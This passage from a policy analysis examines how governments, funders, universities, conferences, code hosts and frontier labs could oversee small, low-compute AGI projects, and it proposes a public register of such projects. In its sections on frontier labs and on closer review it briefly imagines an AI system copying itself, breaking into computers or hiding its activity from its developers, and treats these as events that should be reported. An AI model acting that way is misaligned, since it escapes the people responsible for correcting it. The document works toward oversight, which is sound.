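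Aguirre's liability rules could reach much smaller projects. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. The test for these three traits doesn't depend on compute, so it could apply to a program on a laptop.

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company with assets or insurance more careful. It has less effect on five volunteers who couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, especially if they don't expect their program to work. Any payment would also come after the harm, which is too late for the worst outcomes.

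Sacks also prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's new product liability rules, which start on December 9, 2026, cover software, including AI, but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Many AGI projects on GitHub would probably be exempt.

### What the proposals would do about a project on a laptop

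The table applies the proposals to a small group whose program needs only an ordinary computer.

| Proposal | Effect on the project |
|---|---|
| A fixed threshold of 10²² FLOP or more | None |
| A threshold relative to the largest run | None |
| Anthropic's framework | None |
| The treaty's limits on training and clusters | None |
| The treaty's limits on research | A ban, if the work counts as restricted research |
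| Aguirre's caps | None |
| Aguirre's liability rules | Damages after harm, if the group can pay |

Of these proposals, only the limits on research could stop the project before it caused harm. They are also the hardest to justify in a free society and the hardest to enforce.

### The case against restricting research

Limits on research restrict what people may study and publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so an American ban on publishing AI methods would face a serious challenge in court.

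Such limits have precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. Many countries ban the cloning of human beings. But secrecy can fail even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

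Scher and colleagues justify the restriction by the size of the danger, which they think includes human extinction, and by the likelihood that better methods would make limits on compute alone ineffective. This may persuade people who share their view of the danger, but those who think superintelligence is distant or manageable have little reason to accept such a large loss of freedom.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because research on a laptop leaves little for an inspector to find. The treaty would rely on evidence such as interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers, which work better against large organizations. If each person in a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 98% for a lab with 200 staff and about 10% for a team of five.

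A ban could still slow the team of five. Its members couldn't publish, attend conferences or openly recruit colleagues, so they would have to solve most problems themselves. But they could start from decades of published work on programs like Soar and NARS.

Officials might also ban the wrong research. A broad definition of work toward AGI could include ACT-R, which psychologists use to study human memory, and the Thousand Brains Project, which tests a theory of how the brain recognizes objects. A narrow definition might cover only language models and miss the new method that the rule was meant to catch.

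Suppose there are 125 small projects, the earlier rough estimate for 2020, and one of them would eventually build a dangerous system. Banning all of them would stop 124 harmless projects. If officials banned only ten at random, they would miss the dangerous one 92% of the time. They might choose better than chance, but experts have a poor record of predicting which approach to AI will succeed.

The treaty would leave the details to an international technical body, which could correct mistakes and permit harmless work by updating the definition as the science changed. But if the body published a precise list of forbidden methods, secret projects would learn which ideas the experts considered most promising.

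These objections are strongest for small non-scaling projects, which have a low chance of success in the next few years and which a ban would be least likely to find. The case for limiting research is stronger for language models, where a published improvement can immediately help every developer get around a compute limit. A government worried about other designs could wait to restrict work on a method until a small program using it learned several unrelated kinds of task from scratch. The government would then have a specific target, but the team might already have published its code.

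## Oversight through funders, host institutions and suppliers

Regulators may never hear of a five-person AGI project, but somebody outside the project usually knows about it. The team may have a grant, an office at a university, an account on a code-sharing site or a subscription to a frontier lab's model. These providers can see part of the work and attach conditions to their support, even if the project uses very little computing power.

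| Party | What it knows | What it can require | Whom it reaches | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funder | Plans and yearly results | Conditions before and during the grant | Mostly university and nonprofit groups | Anyone who doesn't need the grant |
| Investor | Plans, accounts and often board papers | Terms in the investment contract | Start-ups | Founders with other offers |
| University | Staff, students and computers | Approval before work starts | Its own researchers | Companies and hobbyists |
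| Journal or conference | The finished paper | Changes before publication | Groups that want academic credit | Groups that post papers themselves or keep quiet |
| Code host | Public code and account details | Obedience to the site's rules | Groups that share code there | Anyone with a copy elsewhere |
| Frontier lab | Requests and files that customers send | Terms of use | Teams that rent its models | Teams that run downloaded models |

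Cloud companies also see part of the work, but as explained earlier, no US rule makes them ask what a customer is building.

### Research funders

A funder has the most influence before it pays. Since 2020, Stanford University has required an Ethics and Society Review for one of its main AI grant programs. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. Professors from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science then comment, and the university releases the money only once the review is complete.

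Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that, of the first 41 proposals, the panel asked for more work on all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. Some had applied partly because they liked the idea of a review, so a less willing group might have changed less. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* that Stanford still required the review five years after it began.

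The wording of a funder's questions affects how applicants address risk. Early applicants at Stanford often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organizers began to demand specific countermeasures. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British trial in which a funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their work. None mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. Precise conditions would probably work better for an AGI funder. It could require a group to keep its program off the internet until somebody has tested it, and to report any unexpected ability within two weeks.

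Such conditions could reach some of the projects that most need them. Fitzgerald and colleagues found a cluster of American university projects that had military research funding, often from agencies such as DARPA, and did no visible work on safety. Those agencies could add a safety condition to their next grants.

The longest record of funders restricting dangerous research comes from biology. In 2017 the US health department adopted a framework for reviewing experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, published by the department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four reviewed projects. Two of them show that a funder's conditions can change a risky project without ending it. The reviewers accepted both in 2018 with recommended changes, which the funder wrote into the terms of the awards (ASPR, *Research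 Reviews*).

Four is a small number, though, and it could mean either that few dangerous experiments existed or that the screening missed them. Outsiders can't easily tell which. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the department did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks or how many projects involved such pathogens.

A stricter policy, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, replaced the earlier rules in July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment and requires everyone involved to attest that a project is not one of them before work or funding can proceed. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. For AI, the policy only sets up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap (Nextgov's *White House’s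 new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)).

Even this policy covers only federally funded work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will only explore what to do about private research. The company Tonix, for example, paid scientists to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* criticizes the lack of any oversight of how others might misuse that work. Private funding is an even bigger gap in AGI oversight, because private companies hosted 39 of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey.

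### Investors

Investors could oversee some of those companies. A venture capital firm reads a start-up's plans before it invests, and a large investor often gets a board seat. Investors could also pay in stages. If a fund promised $20 million and held back half until an outside tester had examined the system, the start-up would have a strong reason to allow the test.

In November 2023 more than 35 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drawn up by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. The commitments were general and carried no penalties. Competition makes firmer terms unlikely, since a famous founder can take money from the investor who sets the fewest conditions. Investors also share in the profits if a project succeeds quickly, but normally lose only their stake if it causes a disaster. A law could require safety terms in large AI investments, but it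 would mostly affect well-funded labs and would not cover a programmer who lives on savings.

### University review boards

Yampolskiy and Fox (2013), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed that research institutions set up AI review boards like those for medical research. Experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI. For AGI research, the board could require supervision, limit funding or impose a partial or complete ban. Fitzgerald and colleagues also thought review boards had an important role because so many AGI projects were at universities.

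Existing boards rarely do this job. American universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A program like NARS has no human subjects, so a board could reasonably decline to review it.

Sorting proposals would also be harder now than in 2013. Thousands of students work on giving language models better memory or planning, and any of that work might lead toward AGI. A board that applied the original test literally would have to review all of it. The board could instead review only projects that state AGI as their goal or produce a surprising result, so most computer science departments would not be affected.

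Yampolskiy and Fox point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on limits for experiments that combine DNA from different species. Scientists have largely followed those limits, but the US National Institutes of Health soon made similar rules a condition of its funding, and the experiments needed a laboratory. An AGI researcher whose university rejects a project, by contrast, can continue it on a laptop at home.

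Universities hosted only 15 of the 72 AGI projects in 2020. Experience in biology gives little reason to expect companies to copy the review boards voluntarily. In a survey of American institutions, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* found that for-profit institutions were less likely than public or nonprofit ones to review experiments that federal policy didn't cover.

### Publishers and code hosts

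Conferences already review AI papers for ethical problems. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, reviewers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020. Prunkl and colleagues report that the conference rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revised their discussion of impacts or removed problematic data. The advisers have little formal power. NeurIPS (2026) says the main program committee alone decides what to publish and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

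A conference can refuse a paper, but the research usually continues. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that ICLR, a leading conference, had flagged for ethics and that were resubmitted or posted elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn. In 217 cases the authors made no visible change to address the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, changed the methods or procedures that had raised the concern. The study excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flagging, but some of the 76 may have changed for other reasons.

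Reviewers also disagree about which papers to flag. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. One flagged 23 for ethics and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Reviewers would probably find it harder to spot a possible route to AGI than a privacy problem.

Conferences receive papers after the research is done. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review some plans earlier and to make authors disclose previous flags when they resubmit. Disclosure would take little effort and would make it harder to seek out a less attentive committee. Neither change would affect a group that publishes its paper only on its own website.

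Code hosts such as GitHub can see when somebody adds code to a project, who contributes and how many people copy it. About half the projects in the 2020 survey had put AGI code online, so a host could contact many of them with a single message. GitHub already restricts some dangerous material. In 2021 it removed working attack code for a flaw in Microsoft's email servers that criminals were exploiting at the time. It then rewrote its rules to allow security research, but reserved the right to step in during an active attack.

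Removing code from a host rarely removes every copy, because the software behind GitHub gives everyone who copies a project its full history. When GitHub took down the video-downloading program youtube-dl in 2020 after a complaint from the music industry, users quickly posted copies elsewhere, and GitHub restored it within a month. Code hosts are therefore more useful for finding and contacting AGI projects than for stopping them.

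### Frontier labs as suppliers

A small team that uses a frontier lab's coding agent may show the lab more of its work than any funder sees. To fix a bug in a reasoning program, the agent may have to read most of the program's code. The lab also knows who is paying and can suspend the account.

Labs' current terms do more to protect their business than to help with this kind of oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic have long forbidden customers to use their models' output to build competing models. They also monitor for uses such as hacking and weapons development, but this monitoring would not normally flag a group that asks for help with a new kind of AI memory.

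A lab could search its customers' requests for promising AGI designs, but most alerts would be false. Suppose ten million people use its coding tools, 125 of them work on small AGI projects, and a detector catches all 125 but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. The detector would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1.2% of the flagged customers would be working on AGI. The lab's staff would then have to read the private code of thousands of people, and the lab, as a competitor, could copy any good idea they found.

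It makes more sense to have a narrower rule that requires a lab to tell the government if its ordinary safety checks uncover strong evidence that a customer's own system is breaking into computers or copying itself. The rule would miss teams that run open models on their own machines, and it might miss some business customers because labs don't keep their requests. It could still catch a careless project, and it wouldn't require labs to judge which research ideas are promising.

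### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Insiders are the people most likely to notice that a small project has become dangerous, but the law protects them unevenly. California's SB 53 protects safety staff only at frontier developers, so it doesn't cover anyone at a project below 10²⁶ operations. A general California law protects employees of any firm who report suspected lawbreaking, though it may not help an engineer who reports a reckless but legal experiment.

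The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including volunteers and trainees as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act violations. Employers generally need an internal reporting channel only if they have at least 50 workers, so small projects usually don't need one. The same problem remains, because there may be no violation to report if the Act's research exemption covers the project. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith, even if the project has broken no rule.

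Incident reporting has similar limits. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only from frontier developers, and the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models covers only those with systemic risk. If a five-person group's program took over someone else's server, these laws would usually not require the group to tell an AI regulator, though the attack might be a crime and the server's owner might report it.

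Aviation has a way to get reports from people who fear punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports. A similar system for AI could accept reports from developers of any size. It would work less well than in aviation because a developer may mistake an early sign of danger for a software bug, whereas a pilot knows what a near-collision looks like.

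### Liability and insurance

Ordinary negligence law already applies to small developers. It matters most when the developer has an employer. A university, for example, may have to pay for damage its staff cause at work, so its lawyers have a reason to ask about a risky experiment. The law is less of a deterrent to a group of volunteers with no assets, because they have little to lose.

Compulsory insurance could make such groups answerable to an insurer, which might inspect the project, set conditions and charge careful developers less. Neither the state laws described earlier nor the EU AI Act requires developers to carry insurance. Meanwhile, since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from business liability policies.

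Insurance would also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Suppose a project has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the group's policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer's expected cost is $10 a year, so it has almost no reason to pay for an inspection. If the law required full cover, hardly any small groups could buy it.

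The United States government promises to cover a nonprofit university's research reactor for up to $500 million in liability beyond the first $250,000, but it also licenses and inspects the reactor. For AGI, there is no agreed inspection standard or complete list of what to inspect.

### A one-page public register

A government could start on that list by asking every group that says it is building AGI to file a short notice once a year. The duty would have no compute, revenue or staff threshold. The notice could ask for:

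- the group's name, a contact person and the countries where its members work
- its staff and budget, in broad bands
- its method, in one sentence
- the most computing it has used in one experiment
- the widest range of tasks that one version of its program has learned
- whether the program can use the internet or change its own code
- who can shut it down

The public could read everything in the notice except private contact details. Filing would be free, and projects would not need permission to continue. A dispersed project would file once, through one of its maintainers, and other countries could accept the same notice.

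The surveys give a rough idea of how many notices to expect.

| Group | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Active projects found in 2020 | 72 | 72 |
| Groups that said they worked on AGI but showed little sign of it | 39 | 111 |
| Projects that the 2020 search may have missed | 53 | 164 |
| Neolabs, if all of them said they were building AGI | 40 | 204 |

These numbers come from different years and count different things, so 200 is only a planning figure for a worldwide register. The United States was the lead country for 32 of the 72 projects, so an American register might receive about 90. If AGI has become a fashionable word among start-ups, the worldwide figure could easily reach 1,000.

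If the notice took four hours of a researcher's time at $75 an hour, it would cost each project $300 a year. Officials might spend three hours on each notice, including reminders and questions. For 200 notices, that comes to 600 hours, or a third of one person's working year. For 1,000 notices, it comes to 3,000 hours, or just under two full-time people. Another full-time person could look for groups that hadn't filed.

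Many of them wouldn't file. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also left companies to decide whether it covered them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published the required audit. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders couldn't tell.

The earlier estimate implied about 105 projects with up to 15 staff. If officials found half of them and 80% of those filed, while 10% of the projects they didn't find filed unprompted, the register would contain about 47, or 45%. The missing projects would include secret ones, hobbyists known only by a username, and groups that avoid the word AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues included some projects that didn't describe themselves as AGI projects, and Safe Superintelligence uses the word superintelligence instead. The definition should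 therefore cover equivalent goals such as "human-level AI", though it would still miss groups that don't state their goal.

Penalties would make this worse by encouraging people to drop the word. In the United States, a duty triggered by what somebody says might also violate the First Amendment. Rewards would work better. The government could offer registered groups free safety testing or some computing time, and conferences could ask for a registration number with each AGI paper. Leading medical journals have tried a similar rule. When they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, the number of trials in the main US registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005.

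Officials could also estimate how many projects the register missed by comparing it with an independent search:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

The total number of projects, N, is about n₁n₂/m, where n₁ is the number on the register, n₂ is the number the search finds, and m is the number on both lists. If the register has 100 small projects, the search finds 80, and 50 appear on both, the total is about 160. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a project more likely to be on the other. A secretive group would avoid both, so the true total would probably be higher.

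### Closer review after a surprising result

Most notices would need no further action. A group would have to send a separate, private report within two weeks if its system did any of the following:

- learned at least three unrelated kinds of task without human text or a separate design for each
- matched, on a public test of general ability, a model that took at least 1,000 times as much computing to train
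- entered a computer or account without permission, or hid what it was doing from its developers

The second condition would have to count the training of any model the group started from. Otherwise a project like s1, which cheaply improved a downloaded model, would qualify.

The Tiny Recursive Model would probably have met the second condition in 2025, when it scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-2. A reviewer could have closed the case quickly, because the model only solved puzzles. ARC Prize reviewed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in a similar way and traced most of its score to training on examples from the test puzzles. AXIOM would not have met the first condition, because its ten arcade games were too similar.

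If one in 20 of 200 registered groups reported a surprising result each year, two outside experts could spend a week on each of the ten cases, for a total of 100 days of work. When a result held up, the reviewers could ask the group to keep the system offline, protect its code and delay publication for 60 days while others tested it. A legal order to delay publication would face the free-speech problems described earlier. A private funder could avoid many of them by making the delay a term of its grant, which the researchers would accept in advance.

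Early reports would save time. In the earlier example, outsiders took three months to notice a dangerous system and officials needed another six to respond. A report after two weeks would cut the total from nine months to about six and a half. Reports from conference reviewers, grant managers and former members would help when a group didn't recognize or disclose its own result.

### Objections to the register

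Well-meant rules can stop useful work. In 2025 the US government paused 40 biology projects while it decided which were too dangerous, and they remained paused under the policy of July 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Even some supporters of stricter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)).

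Filing a $300 notice that doesn't block any project is a much smaller burden, and a researcher is unlikely to move abroad to avoid it. The better objection is that the burden could grow, because a later government could use the list of AGI projects to ban them. The law could bar officials from using a notice as evidence against the person who filed it, and could make the register expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it. A later legislature could repeal those protections, so people who distrust the government would still have some reason not to register.

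Reviewing surprising results would have a greater drawback because it could delay good research. Conference organizers have faced this problem with ethics flags. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that too many flags burden reviewers and may hold back valuable work. Clear conditions for review would help, and so would a fixed deadline after which the group could continue unless reviewers had found a specific danger.

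False reassurance is harder to prevent. Prunkl and colleagues warn that statements about a project's impact can make people feel safe if they leave out or play down the risks. A minister who sees 200 harmless notices might conclude that small projects are under control, even though the most worrying project never filed one. Publishing an estimate of the number of missing projects beside the list would make that mistake less likely, but it wouldn't show how dangerous those projects are.

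The most serious objection is about priorities. Frontier labs are much more likely to build AGI in the next few years, and every official who reads notices from hobbyists could be checking a frontier model instead. At 200 notices, the register, the search for missing groups and the reviews would occupy about two people, or 4% of an agency with 50 staff. That is hard to justify if small projects account for only 1% of the danger and the agency can't keep up with the labs.

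A university or nonprofit could run the register instead, much as GCRI ran its surveys, and ask for voluntary notices first. That would take no inspectors away from the labs and would produce the first systematic count since 2020. If most groups ignored the register, the government would learn this at little expense. If several groups reported results that experts couldn't explain, the government would have a much better reason to assign its own staff to them.
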